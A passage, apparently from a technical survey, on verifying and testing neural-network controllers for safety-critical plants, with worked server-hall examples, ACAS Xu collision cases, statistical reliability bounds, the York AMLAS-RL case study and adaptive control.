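| 964 | 1,198 | The network kept turning right in the last few seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the collision |
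| 111 | 390 | As the intruder passed directly behind, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn |

In the last encounter, the switch probably occurred because of the angle convention the networks use. The angle to an intruder directly behind jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved.

In the second encounter, the system caused a collision that would not have happened without it. Developers commonly judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the total number of simulated near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions.

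The Reluplex results do not contradict these findings. The second encounter never enters the input ranges that the ten properties cover. Adding more properties of the same kind might not help, because a gentle right turn at nine nautical miles looks harmless on its own. It is dangerous only because of what happens in the next 53 seconds, and predicting that requires a model of how the aircraft move.

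Bak and Tran also obtained a limited proof of safety. With the aircraft's own speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, their software checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs, so anyone relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft's software. The software also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could enter and leave the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran explain how to cover the time between checks, but they did not do so for this proof.

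### Deriving the property from a proven envelope

A property of one decision can guarantee the safety of the whole loop if engineers choose it for that purpose. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method for this called VerSAILLE. It has three steps:

1. Engineers use a theorem prover to show that a general control strategy, such as "brake in time and otherwise do as you like", keeps the plant inside a safety envelope indefinitely.
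2. Software derives a formula from the proof that says which actions the strategy allows in each state.
3. A network verifier looks for a state inside the envelope in which the network chooses an action that the formula forbids.

If no such state exists, every action keeps the plant inside the envelope, where the formula also allows the network's next action. The loop therefore stays safe for as long as it runs.

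*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a simplified example. A car must stay at a positive position p, and its controller chooses a velocity v that applies for up to T seconds. The envelope is p > 0, and an action is permitted if p + Tv > 0. Suppose a network always chooses v = −0.5p. If T is 1 second, the car's next position is at least 0.5p, so the network passes. If T is 3 seconds, the car could reach −0.5p, so the same network fails. The check therefore requires knowing how long each chosen velocity can apply.

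Realistic formulas are harder to check because most network verifiers accept only linear ones, and braking distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that extends such verifiers to polynomials, and applied it to cruise control, a version of ACAS X and a steering task. In their comparison, existing closed-loop tools could not guarantee safety for an unlimited time. Those tools calculate forwards from the starting states and overestimate the possible range a little at every step, until the range is too wide to be useful. Their guarantees typically cover seconds, whereas a cruise control has to be safe on a trip of any length. When a network fails the check, the new tool can list all the regions where the network chooses forbidden actions. Engineers can then retrain the network in those regions or assign them to a backup controller.

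The guarantee depends on the network receiving correct information about the plant. A car with a camera, for example, has to work out from the images where the other cars are. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) used a similar kind of proof with camera images. They had to assume that the image-recognition software was never wrong about a position by more than a fixed distance. They called this a strong assumption because nobody had a method for verifying it or convincing evidence that it covered all the ways such software fails.

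### When the simulator and the proof disagree

Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a shared case study in which a neural network drives a car on a motorway. The organisers supplied a written specification and a simulator for training. The researchers modelled a single lane with another car ahead or behind, and allowed the reaction time and braking power to vary within limits. They proved that a car following their control strategy never collides, however long it drives.

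The specification was inconsistent with the simulator. The researchers tried to correct the inconsistencies and then checked two networks trained in the simulator. They found many states in which the networks chose unsafe actions, and took these as a sign of problems in the training environment.

They call the mismatch a model-to-simulation gap. It lies between two descriptions of the plant, one used for the proof and one for training, unlike the familiar gap between a simulator and the real world. Suppose the backup takes four minutes to stop the air from warming in the proof's model of the server hall, but only two in the simulator. The policy will learn that 30.5 °C is harmless, because the simulated air never passes 32 °C from there. The verifier will then report a violation, although every training run was safe.

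After such a violation, engineers have to measure the plant to find out which of the two descriptions is wrong. If the real backup takes two minutes, the network may be fine and the proof needlessly strict. The check is useful in either case, because training results alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

If a network fails the check, engineers can still use the formula from the proof in a runtime monitor or a shield. Verification needs much more computation beforehand but lets the network run without a monitor, which matters for plants with no obvious backup action.

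### How far proofs reach

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Network verifiers have improved since Reluplex, and they compete each year in VNN-COMP. In 2022 its benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Verifiers usually check how such classifiers respond to small changes to particular images, which cover a much smaller part of the possible inputs than a controller's operating domain would.

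The closed loop is harder because the software has to carry the bounds through the network and the plant many times. Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for these problems. Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, present a method for spacecraft. They insert the network into the equations of motion and approximate the resulting paths by polynomials. These describe how an outcome, such as the closest approach to a target, depends on the starting position and velocity. They then bound each polynomial's values, adding an allowance for the approximation error.

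The software splits the set of starting states wherever the polynomials are too inaccurate. With a polynomial of degree n, the largest error over a region of radius r is at most Crⁿ⁺¹ for some constant C. Halving the radius therefore divides the bound by 2ⁿ⁺¹, or 64 for a polynomial of degree 5. A modest number of splits can be enough if the paths vary smoothly, but each additional variable in the starting state adds another direction to split. Evans and Armellin apply the method to a planar manoeuvre near a target in orbit and to a transfer from Earth to Mars.

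Zheng and colleagues see severe obstacles to directly verifying the large language and vision models that some robots now use, because the networks are so large and it is hard to state what they should do. They recommend concentrating proofs on smaller components with precise requirements. They also caution that a verified property is useful in practice only if it is connected to what the whole system has to do, as the ACAS Xu case illustrates.

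### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification searches for a run that breaks the specification. It needs only a simulator and a way to score each run, so the network can be of any size or type. The software picks some conditions, simulates a run and computes the robustness margin, which is negative if the run violates the formula. It then changes the conditions to try to reduce the margin, and repeats this until the margin falls below zero or time runs out.

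Suppose engineers test the learned controller in the server hall with the backup switched off. The controller keeps the air at 27 − 2L °C, where L is the server load on a scale from 0 to 1. Then the cooling stops for d minutes, and the air warms by 0.1 + 0.4L °C per minute. The margin of "always (T ≤ 32)" is then

5 + 2L − (0.1 + 0.4L)d.

The search software does not know this formula and learns the margin only by simulating runs. It may choose any load and any interruption of up to 15 minutes:

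| Run | Load L | Interruption d, minutes | Hottest air, °C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 29.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 15 | 30.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 15 | 31.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 15 | 32.5 | −0.5 |

The search finds a failure in the fifth run. Only about 0.4% of all combinations of load and interruption cause a failure, so random sampling would take about 230 runs on average to find one. The search needs fewer runs because it uses the margin, which shows that run 4 came closer to failing than run 3, whereas a pass-or-fail result would be the same for both.

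Real searches involve many more quantities, and the margin may have several low points. A search can then stop at one where the margin is still positive and miss a failure elsewhere. Search tools reduce this risk by restarting from different conditions or by occasionally accepting a change that raises the margin.

The ACAS Xu networks show how much random sampling can miss. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters, the number used to evaluate the original networks, and repeated this a hundred times. When the aircraft flew at the same height, each batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different heights and were approaching the same one, the average was 0.07, and more than nine batches in ten contained no collision. The backward search had found a collision of this second kind in which the aircraft controlled by the network flew at 964 feet per second. In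 all the random encounters of this kind, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 343 feet per second.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Falsification can return a failure that hardly ever happens. A 15-minute interruption at full load breaks the hall's specification, but the owner may care more about a milder combination of faults that occurs more often. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failing run. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and used it to find likely near mid-air collisions in simulations of an ACAS X prototype.

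Engineers first estimate how probable each disturbance is, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pump failure. Software then learns, often by reinforcement learning, to choose disturbances that make the controller fail. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is the most probable. If a run ends without a failure, the software receives a large penalty, which is smaller the closer the run came to failing.

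Suppose the servers in the hall run at full load on one day in 10. A 15-minute interruption happens on one day in 50,000, and a 9-minute one on one day in 50. On one day in 500, the learned controller's sensor reads 3 °C too low, so the controller lets the air get 3 °C warmer than it intends. Suppose also that these events are independent.

| Failing run at full load | Hottest air, °C | Probability per day | Sum of natural logarithms |
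|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute interruption, correct sensor | 32.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | −13.1 |
| 9-minute interruption, sensor 3 °C too low | 32.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | −12.4 |

The run with the faulty sensor is twice as likely, even though it requires two faults at once. A better sensor might therefore prevent more failures than a more reliable pump. This ranking depends on the accuracy of the probabilities engineers supply. If the sensor fault occurs on one day in 5,000, the long interruption becomes the more likely cause.

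Neither probability is the controller's failure rate, because that rate includes every way the controller can fail. A thousand unlikely failing runs may together contribute more to it than the single most likely one.

### What each result entitles engineers to claim

A proof shows that the controller meets the requirement in every state the engineers analysed, as long as the assumptions hold, which testing cannot do. The result applies only to the version of the software they analysed, including any rounding, and it may be worthless if the requirement is wrong. A failed proof attempt is inconclusive unless it produces a failing input that engineers can reproduce. For example, the first attempt on the two-unit network gave a lower bound of 34%, although the fans never run below 50% in that range.

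One failing run refutes the claim that the controller always meets its specification in the simulator. Engineers then have to replay the run in a more accurate simulator, or on the plant if that is safe, because the fault may lie in the simulation. They also have to decide whether the run's conditions fall within the operating domain. A failing run does not show how often failures occur, especially if it was found by a search for failures.

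A search that finds no failure supports the weakest claim. If engineers drew the runs at random from realistic conditions, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. They cannot do this with runs from a guided search, because the software chose those runs for being close to failure rather than at random. They can report how extensively they searched and the smallest margin they found. A smallest margin of 3 °C is more reassuring than one of 0.1 °C, but a different search might still find a failure.

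Searching first makes sense in most projects. A search takes little work to set up, works with any network and produces failing runs that engineers can use for retraining. A proof is worth attempting when the network is small, its inputs are a few measured quantities and the engineers trust their equations for the plant, as they might in the server hall. For a large network that steers by camera, they will usually have to combine searches with a runtime monitor. Every retrained version needs a new proof and should also be tested on the failing runs found in earlier versions.

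## Deciding whether the test results are enough

Engineers can use random trials to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit depends on the number of trials and failures, and on assumptions that often don't hold in real plants.

### Days without a failure

Suppose the owner of the server hall wants evidence that the learned controller has at most one bad day in 1,000, where a bad day is one on which it breaks any of its formulas. If each day is bad with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n good days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually ask for 95% confidence. They choose n so that a controller exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through the test:

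(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 days, or about 8 years. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so a rate ten times lower takes ten times as long to demonstrate. Demonstrating the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years.

The 95% is how often the test would fail a controller exactly at the limit, not the probability that the controller is good enough. If a company tested 20 controllers that were all exactly at the limit, one would pass on average.

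A bad day during the test doesn't make the results useless. With k failures in n trials, the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. The failure-free formula is the case k = 0. To support the same claim about the hall, engineers would need:

| Bad days during the test | Length of the test, days | Years |
|---|---|---|
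| 0 | 2,995 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 17.2 |

The bound is exact only if the trials are independent, all have the same chance of failure, and the engineers fixed the number of trials in advance. Days in a server hall are not independent, because hot days come in spells. If the controller fails only in a certain kind of heatwave, each summer counts as one trial, so eight years of data provide only eight trials. Eight summers without a failure are compatible with a controller that fails in up to 31% of summers.

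The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons why one robot trial's result may be related to the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this with a model in which a failure can make the next run more or less likely to fail.

### Why tests cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

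In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can confirm the failure rates that aviation requires. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in 10¹⁰ hours. A system that fails at this rate would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

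Butler and Finelli then examined several ways around the problem. Testers can run some programs faster than real time. A program that receives one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, would take only 1.3 years to test. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of that time to process them, so testers can't run it much faster than real time.

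Another idea is to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years.

Redundancy, the most attractive idea, is easy to overrate because programmers often make the same mistakes. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, the system follows the majority, and each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two versions actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, that estimate is too optimistic by a factor of about 300, and a year of testing would probably not reveal the error.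 In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts.

The server hall's target of one exceedance in 100 years depends on the same kind of multiplication. The owner assumed that the learned controller loses control once in two years and that the backup fails one time in 50. At 95% confidence, six years without a loss of control would support the first figure, and 149 successful starts in a row would support the second. Testing the combination directly would take 300 years.

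Because the backup's target is so loose, the hall's engineers can deliberately make the controller lose control in various ways and start the backup 149 times under those conditions. This option is unavailable for a target of 10⁻⁹. The tests measure how often the backup fails when the controller has already failed, which is the number required for the multiplication. They cover only the kinds of failure that the engineers think to provoke.

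For life-critical software, Butler and Finelli saw no choice but to either accept a higher failure rate or stop claiming that experiments had confirmed the required one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at its strictest level, even though it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

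### Counting evidence from before the test

The failure-free formula does not account for anything engineers knew before the test, such as proofs about the network or the record of similar systems. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge by starting with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updating it with the test results. However, few people can justify a complete prior distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior they chose.

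Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p, for any p above ε, is

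θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In this worst case, a system that misses the target has a failure rate of exactly p, the rate at which a test is least likely to detect the miss.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a self-driving car that has to match the death rate of human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The developers' target was a rate 100 times lower. The hall figures below use the same formula with ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001.

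| Method | Days without a failure, server hall | Miles without a death, car |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free formula | 2,995 | 275 million |
| Bayesian, 90% confident beforehand | 830 | 69 million |
| Bayesian, 10% confident beforehand | 5,710 | 476 million |

The entire reduction in testing comes from the 90% figure, so the assessor has to defend it. The assessor can base it on the share of similar systems, developed and checked in the same way, that later turned out to be as safe as intended, but a new kind of learned controller may have no such record. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than ε, and it requires a lot of testing once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles, while classical statistics required 5 billion.

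These results help with moderate failure rates but do not weaken Butler and Finelli's argument about rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Ten thousand hours without a failure are so few compared with a billion that they barely change an assessor's confidence. To finish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low, the assessor would have to start with almost 95%.

The test records also need to give the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. They show that if a log counts failures without giving their type, even an attempt to use the data cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the hall, engineers should therefore record needless backup starts and missed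 ones separately. To tell whether a backup start was needed, they have to work out, usually by simulation, whether the air would have passed 32 °C without it.

### Stopping a test early

Engineers are often tempted to look at the results before deciding how long to continue a test. Suppose they plan a test of 2,995 days, see one bad day, and extend the test to the 4,742 days in the table for one failure. A controller at the limit would pass either test alone 5% of the time, but with the option to extend, it would pass 7.6% of the time.

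Sequential tests let engineers check the results after every trial because the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. The classic version is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. For the hall, engineers might choose a good rate of one bad day in 10,000 and an unacceptable rate of one in 1,000. Each day, they calculate how many times as likely the results so far are under the unacceptable rate as under the good rate. A good day lowers this ratio by about 0.09%, and a bad day multiplies it by 10. If the engineers approve the controller when the ratio falls to 1/19 and reject it when the ratio reaches 19, each kind of mistake has a probability of about 5%.

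Under this rule, they would approve the controller after 3,270 days without a bad day. Each bad day would add 2,557 days to that requirement, and they would reject the controller if it had two bad days within the first 1,844. A good controller has to run slightly longer than in the fixed test, but a controller with one bad day in 100 would usually fail within a year. The rule takes longest to reach a decision when the true failure rate lies between the two chosen rates. It is still valid only if the days are independent and the failure rate is constant.

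*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for comparing two robot policies. Researchers usually run only 10 to 60 trials of a policy, because someone has to reset the scene each time. With STEP, they choose an error rate and a maximum number of trials, then run the policies in pairs of trials. After each pair, they use a precomputed rule to decide whether to declare one policy better or continue. The rule limits the chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better, whatever the two true success rates are. If the policies are too similar to distinguish within the maximum number of trials, the test ends without a verdict.

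In simulations and experiments with real robot arms, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods. In one comparison across several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated runs. STEP assumes researchers draw the starting conditions of every trial independently from the same distribution. It also only compares policies, so the better one may still fail far too often.

A handful of trials reveals little about small differences, whatever the stopping rule. According to *Physical AI*, researchers need about 356 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), in which researchers ran ten trials per task, gives an interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate when all ten trials succeed. Measuring how well each run went, rather than just whether it succeeded, can provide more information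 per trial, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to such measures. For a controller, the robustness margin would be a natural measure to use.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous conditions more common and then correct the failure count, a method called importance sampling. If a condition has probability P in service and Q in the simulation, each failure under that condition counts as P/Q of a failure.

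Take again the hall's 15-minute cooling interruption, which happens on one day in 50,000 and overheats the air only at full load, on one day in 10. Ordinary simulation would need an average of 500,000 days to produce one failure. Engineers instead simulate 1,000 days and include the interruption on half of them. About 50 of those 500 days end in failure. Each counts as (1/50,000) / (1/2) = 1/25,000 of a failure, so the estimated rate is

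50 × (1/25,000) / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per day.

With 50 failures, the standard error is about 14% of the estimate. This estimate is much more precise than one based on a single failure, and it took 500 times fewer days to obtain.

The method works well only if the engineers know which conditions to make more common. The hall also overheats when a 9-minute interruption coincides with a faulty sensor at full load, on four days in a million. The 1,000 simulated days would almost certainly not include this combination. The estimate would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ when the true rate is 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the engineers could not detect the underestimate from the standard error, which would be small.

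The result of importance sampling, like that of adaptive stress testing, depends on the probabilities that the engineers supply. Salako and Muhammad point out that importance sampling usually requires validated models, which may be harder to obtain than the simulated failures.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a limit on the next result by ranking earlier ones. Suppose software forecasts each day's highest air temperature in the hall. Engineers take 99 past days, subtract the forecast from the actual peak on each, and sort the errors from lowest to highest. If the 95th error is 1.2 °C, there is at least a 95% chance that tomorrow's peak will be no more than 1.2 °C above its forecast. This is because tomorrow's error, ranked with the 99 past errors, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and in 95 of them it is no higher than 1.2 °C.

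For a permitted error rate α and n past results sorted from smallest to largest, engineers use the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. They don't need to know how the errors are distributed. They also don't need the forecasting software to be accurate, although bad software makes the limit too wide to be useful.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the days carries no information. If the 99 days are from spring and tomorrow is the first day of a heatwave, tomorrow's error is more likely to be near the top of the ranking. The 95% is also an average over all days, so the limit could fail on half of all hot days and still hold on 95% of days overall.

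For an error rate of one in 1,000, conformal prediction needs only 999 past days, about a third of the 2,995 in the failure-free test. But the claim is weaker, because its probability is also an average over all the sets of 999 days the engineers might have collected. For the set they did collect, they can be only 63% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a related ranking argument that does give a confidence level. They run a controller N times from randomly chosen starting states and record the smallest robustness margin. With confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the probability that a new run will have a margin at least that large is 1 − ε or more. For 95% confidence and ε = 0.001, N is again 2,995. They give every starting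 state the same weight, so the guarantee may not match the failure rate in service, where some states are much more common than others.

### When simulated runs may count

A simulator could run 2,995 days in an afternoon, but the result describes the simulated hall. Engineers can apply it to the real hall if they know how much the two can differ.

*A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) tightens the requirement in simulation to allow for differences between simulation and reality. In the simplest version, engineers find the largest difference between a real run and a simulated run with the same controller and starting conditions. If the real air is never more than 0.8 °C warmer than the simulated air, the real air will stay below 32 °C whenever the simulated air stays below 31.2 °C.

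This can be needlessly strict, since the largest difference may occur on cool nights, when it does no harm. Ghosh and colleagues therefore consider only cases in which the simulated run meets the requirement but the real run breaks it. If the simulated air came within 0.3 °C of the limit in every such case, tightening the limit by slightly more than 0.3 °C excludes them all. In their case studies, which used simulators in place of a real drone and a real car, this allowed safe control in more situations than the simple version did.

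Engineers still have to measure the difference on the real plant, and the number of real runs limits what they can claim. After 299 real runs in which the difference never exceeded 0.8 °C, they can be 95% confident that it exceeds 0.8 °C in at most 1% of runs. The failure rate in service could then be as high as 1% plus the rate at which simulated runs break the tightened limit. A million simulated runs that all stayed within that limit would make the second part tiny, but not the 1%. To claim a lower failure rate from the same real runs, engineers need a physical argument for the 0.8 °C, such as measured heat flows that make a larger difference impossible.

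Simulation is therefore most valuable when the uncertainty comes from combinations of conditions rather than from the physics. A hall's response to a given load and outdoor temperature is easy to check on a few real days, and the simulator can cover thousands of combinations that might take decades to occur.

### After retraining

Retraining a controller restarts the count of days without a failure. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a test supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested.

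Even a clear improvement can introduce new failures. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026), researchers modified a driving policy to correct its unsafe behaviour. The modified policy was safe in 117 of the 244 scenarios that the original had failed, but unsafe in 13 of the 1,464 that the original had passed. If a retrained cooling controller lost the same share of its earlier successes, 27 of 2,995 good days would become bad ones.

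Krasowski and colleagues first test a simple controller while adding random changes to its actions, and then train a policy that chooses the changes itself, within the same range. The trained policy will probably be safe too, but it doesn't choose its changes at random, so they test it from the beginning.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence from an old version can carry over to a new one. The assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and Zhao and colleagues again assume the least favourable case. The table continues the earlier example, in which the old version had completed 830 days or 69 million miles without a failure and the assessor was 90% confident beforehand.

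| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further days, server hall | Further miles, car |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 242 | 19 million |
| 80% | 2,190 | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the ambitious target, but is less confident about the new one. If engineers can justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, they would do better to start again. Otherwise, they need a strong reason to believe that it is no worse than the old one. A proof that both versions keep the hall inside the same safety envelope could provide that reason for the strict temperature limit, but not for compressor wear.

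Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, distinguish checks that engineers can easily repeat from those that need a physical test. Engineers can rerun a proof about a small network overnight, so there is no point in arguing for keeping the old one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording which checks engineers ran on which version of each component, and marking the dependent checks as out of date when a component changes. This also catches indirect effects. For example, if an update rescales the temperature readings before they reach the network, a limit that engineers proved for the old scale may now refer to different temperatures.

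### The York delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues at the University of York demonstrated their AMLAS-RL method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials. A verification team then ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team used another 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle, then analysed the model with model-checking software.

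| Measure | Limit | Developers' trials | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean time steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The researchers compared these figures directly with the limits, without allowing for chance. For 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 57.6%, so the true success rate could be below 60%. A policy that completes 59% of missions would score at least 60% in more than a quarter of such tests. The developers needed about 626 successes to support the claim that the true rate exceeds 60%. If the true rate is 60.2%, 160,000 trials would give them only about a 50% chance of showing this. Training a better policy would be easier, since one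 that completes 65% of missions would pass the 1,000-trial test about 95% of the time.

The vehicle may spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones on each mission, and a mean across missions cannot show that it obeys this limit. If it spent 10 steps there in four missions out of five and 40 in the fifth, the mean would be 16, but a fifth of the missions would break the limit. The developers planned to record the time for every trial, so they could have counted the missions that exceeded the limit. The requirement also needs a permitted failure rate, because no finite number of trials can show that a violation never happens.

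The evidence on collisions is better. There were 27 collisions in the 500 random trials, which gives an upper bound of about 7.4%, comfortably within the 10% limit. Near the obstacle, there were 19 in 250 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 11%, so the 7.6% in the table doesn't show that the vehicle meets the limit there. The developers' figure of 7.56% contains an error, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.

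The printed formulas for the model checker also contain a mistake. The definitions use state 2 for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal, but the requirements swap them. Read literally, the requirements are that the vehicle collide in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%. The reported results agree with the ordinary trials, so the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the software.

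Imrie and colleagues found that the vehicle missed two requirements near the obstacle, one for success rate and one for time in unsafe zones. The finding on unsafe zones is solid, since the mean could be 23.48 steps only if some missions exceeded 20. The finding on success rate is less certain, because with 144 successes in 250 trials, the true rate could be as high as 63%. Still, the developers have to show that the vehicle meets the requirement, and these trials don't show that. The researchers recommended revising the training and test plans.

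The verification team in the case study found this weakness because of how AMLAS-RL divides the work. Its six stages cover the scope, the safety requirements, the plans for training and testing, the training, verification and deployment. The team settles the requirements before training, so it can't adjust them to suit the policy it gets. The verification team writes its own plan, which the developers don't see while they work, so they can't tune the policy to the final tests. Fresh trials also correct the inflated results that come from picking the best of several candidates. The random trials didn't reveal the problem near the obstacle, which the verification team found only because it had looked for situations likely to cause trouble.

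The plans should also set the number of trials and the pass mark, such as 626 successes in 1,000. Because AMLAS-RL sends a failed policy back for another attempt, the plans should limit the chance of passing by luck across repeated attempts. A policy with a true success rate of exactly 60% has about a 5% chance of reaching 626 successes in one test, but if ten such policies are tested, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

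## Specifying a controller that keeps learning in service

An adaptive controller changes its parameters while it runs, so no version lasts long enough for engineers to measure its failure rate. They therefore specify how the plant should respond whatever the current parameters are, and limit how the parameters may change.

### Following a reference model

In model reference adaptive control, which dates from the late 1950s, engineers describe the desired response with a set of equations called the reference model. Software runs this model alongside the plant and measures the difference between their outputs, called the tracking error. An adaptation law then changes the controller's parameters to reduce the error.

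Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues, in *Stability and Performance Metrics for Adaptive Flight Control*, give the equations for aircraft with many interacting quantities. For a plant with a single quantity x, they reduce to:

| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Plant | dx/dt = ax + bu |
| Reference model | dxₘ/dt = −aₘxₘ + aₘr |
| Controller | u = kₓx + kᵣr |
| Tracking error | e = x − xₘ |
| Adaptation laws | dkₓ/dt = −γxe and dkᵣ/dt = −γre |

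Here r is the command and u is the control action. The engineers choose aₘ, which sets how quickly the plant should respond, and the adaptation gain γ, which sets how quickly the controller learns. They don't know the values of a or b, only that b is positive. If the command is positive and x rises above the model's output, kᵣ falls and the controller responds less strongly to the command.

The server hall needs only one adjustable parameter. Suppose the air warms at θL − u °C per minute, where L is the server load from 0 to 1, u is the cooling and θ is the warming at full load. The designers assumed that θ was 0.3, but it is really 0.5. They want the air to return to 25 °C smoothly, so their reference model is

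dTₘ/dt = −0.2(Tₘ − 25).

The controller applies u = 0.2(T − 25) + θ̂L, where θ̂ is its current estimate of θ. The adaptation law is dθ̂/dt = γLe, so the estimate rises whenever the air is warmer than the model. With γ = 0.01, full load and a start at 27 °C, the equations give:

| Minute | Reference model, °C | Air, °C | Error, °C | Estimate θ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 0 | 0.30 |
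| 10 | 25.3 | 26.0 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 25.0 | 25.3 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 60 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Without adaptation, the air would settle 1 °C above the target and stay there.

To prove that the tracking error e shrinks to zero, engineers can combine it with the estimation error θ − θ̂ in one number, V = e² + (θ − θ̂)²/γ. Under these equations V changes at a rate of −0.4e², so it never grows, and it falls whenever there is any tracking error. The proof assumes that θ is constant, that nothing else disturbs the air and that the cooling acts at once.

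A reference model defines the expected behaviour without a record of anyone doing the task. For a piloted aircraft, however, the model's numbers still depend partly on people. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues explain that test pilots traditionally rate an aircraft's handling from 1 to 10. Military specifications give numerical criteria for good handling, which engineers can build into the model.

### What a small error can hide

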